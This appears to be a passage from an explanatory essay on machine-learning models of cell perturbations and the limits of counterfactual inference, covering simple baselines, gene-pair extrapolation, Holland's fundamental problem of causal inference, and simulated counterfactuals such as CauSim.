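Newer models follow the proposal more closely. The model in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* learns from perturbation experiments from the start, and it covers chemicals as well as genes. Its developers compared it with CPA, GEARS, foundation models trained on unperturbed cells, and the no-change rule. A comparison with the averages and sums that earlier models failed to beat would be the most informative. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models Across Four Datasets* reported in 2026 that simple methods were still competitive on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a stimulus already tested on others.

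More experiments will help, but they can cover only a small part of what biologists might ask. The first dataset of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues has measurements for 19,264 genes, which form about 186 million pairs, but the experiment perturbed only 124 of those pairs. Any model has to extrapolate to the rest, which requires an assumption about how effects combine. One such assumption is that they add, and the deep-learning models have not yet learned a better one from the data they have.

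### One patient, two outcomes

Even an experiment on every gene pair, or on every patient in the world, would leave some counterfactual questions unanswered. Sequencing a cell's RNA normally destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell with and without a perturbation. Similarly, once a patient has received one treatment, nobody can observe the outcome under the other. Stith and colleagues present this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name that goes back to the statistician Paul Holland in 1986. Averages over similar patients do not solve it, because people with identical records can still respond differently to the same treatment.

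The averaging formula gives the same kind of result here as it did for the supplement. No randomised trial can tell apart the two earlier models, in which a treatment affects either nobody (Y = U) or everybody (Y = X xor U). Suppose a simulator produces both equally often, and a patient took the treatment and recovered. The probability that this patient needed the treatment to recover is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second, so the network's ideal answer is 0.5 after any number of trials. If the simulator produced the second model nine times in ten, the ideal answer would be 0.9.

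*CauSim* supplies thousands of simulated counterfactuals, but these do not remove the limit. The researchers can compute them because they have the program, just as Bareinboim and colleagues could for the patients in their drug model. A language model can learn from such examples how to calculate counterfactuals, but it would need another source for the equations that describe a real patient.

Better measurement sometimes provides them. If a blood test revealed U, a trial could examine the patients with U = 0 separately. If all of them recovered with the treatment and none without it, every treated patient in that group needed the treatment to recover. This works only when the test result and the treatment together determine the outcome, and few medical tests come close to that. Doctors can also give the same patient the treatment on one day and withhold it on another. They then have to assume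 that the patient's condition is the same on both days and that the first dose has worn off. That is reasonable for a mild recurring headache, but the method can't be used for a patient who has died.
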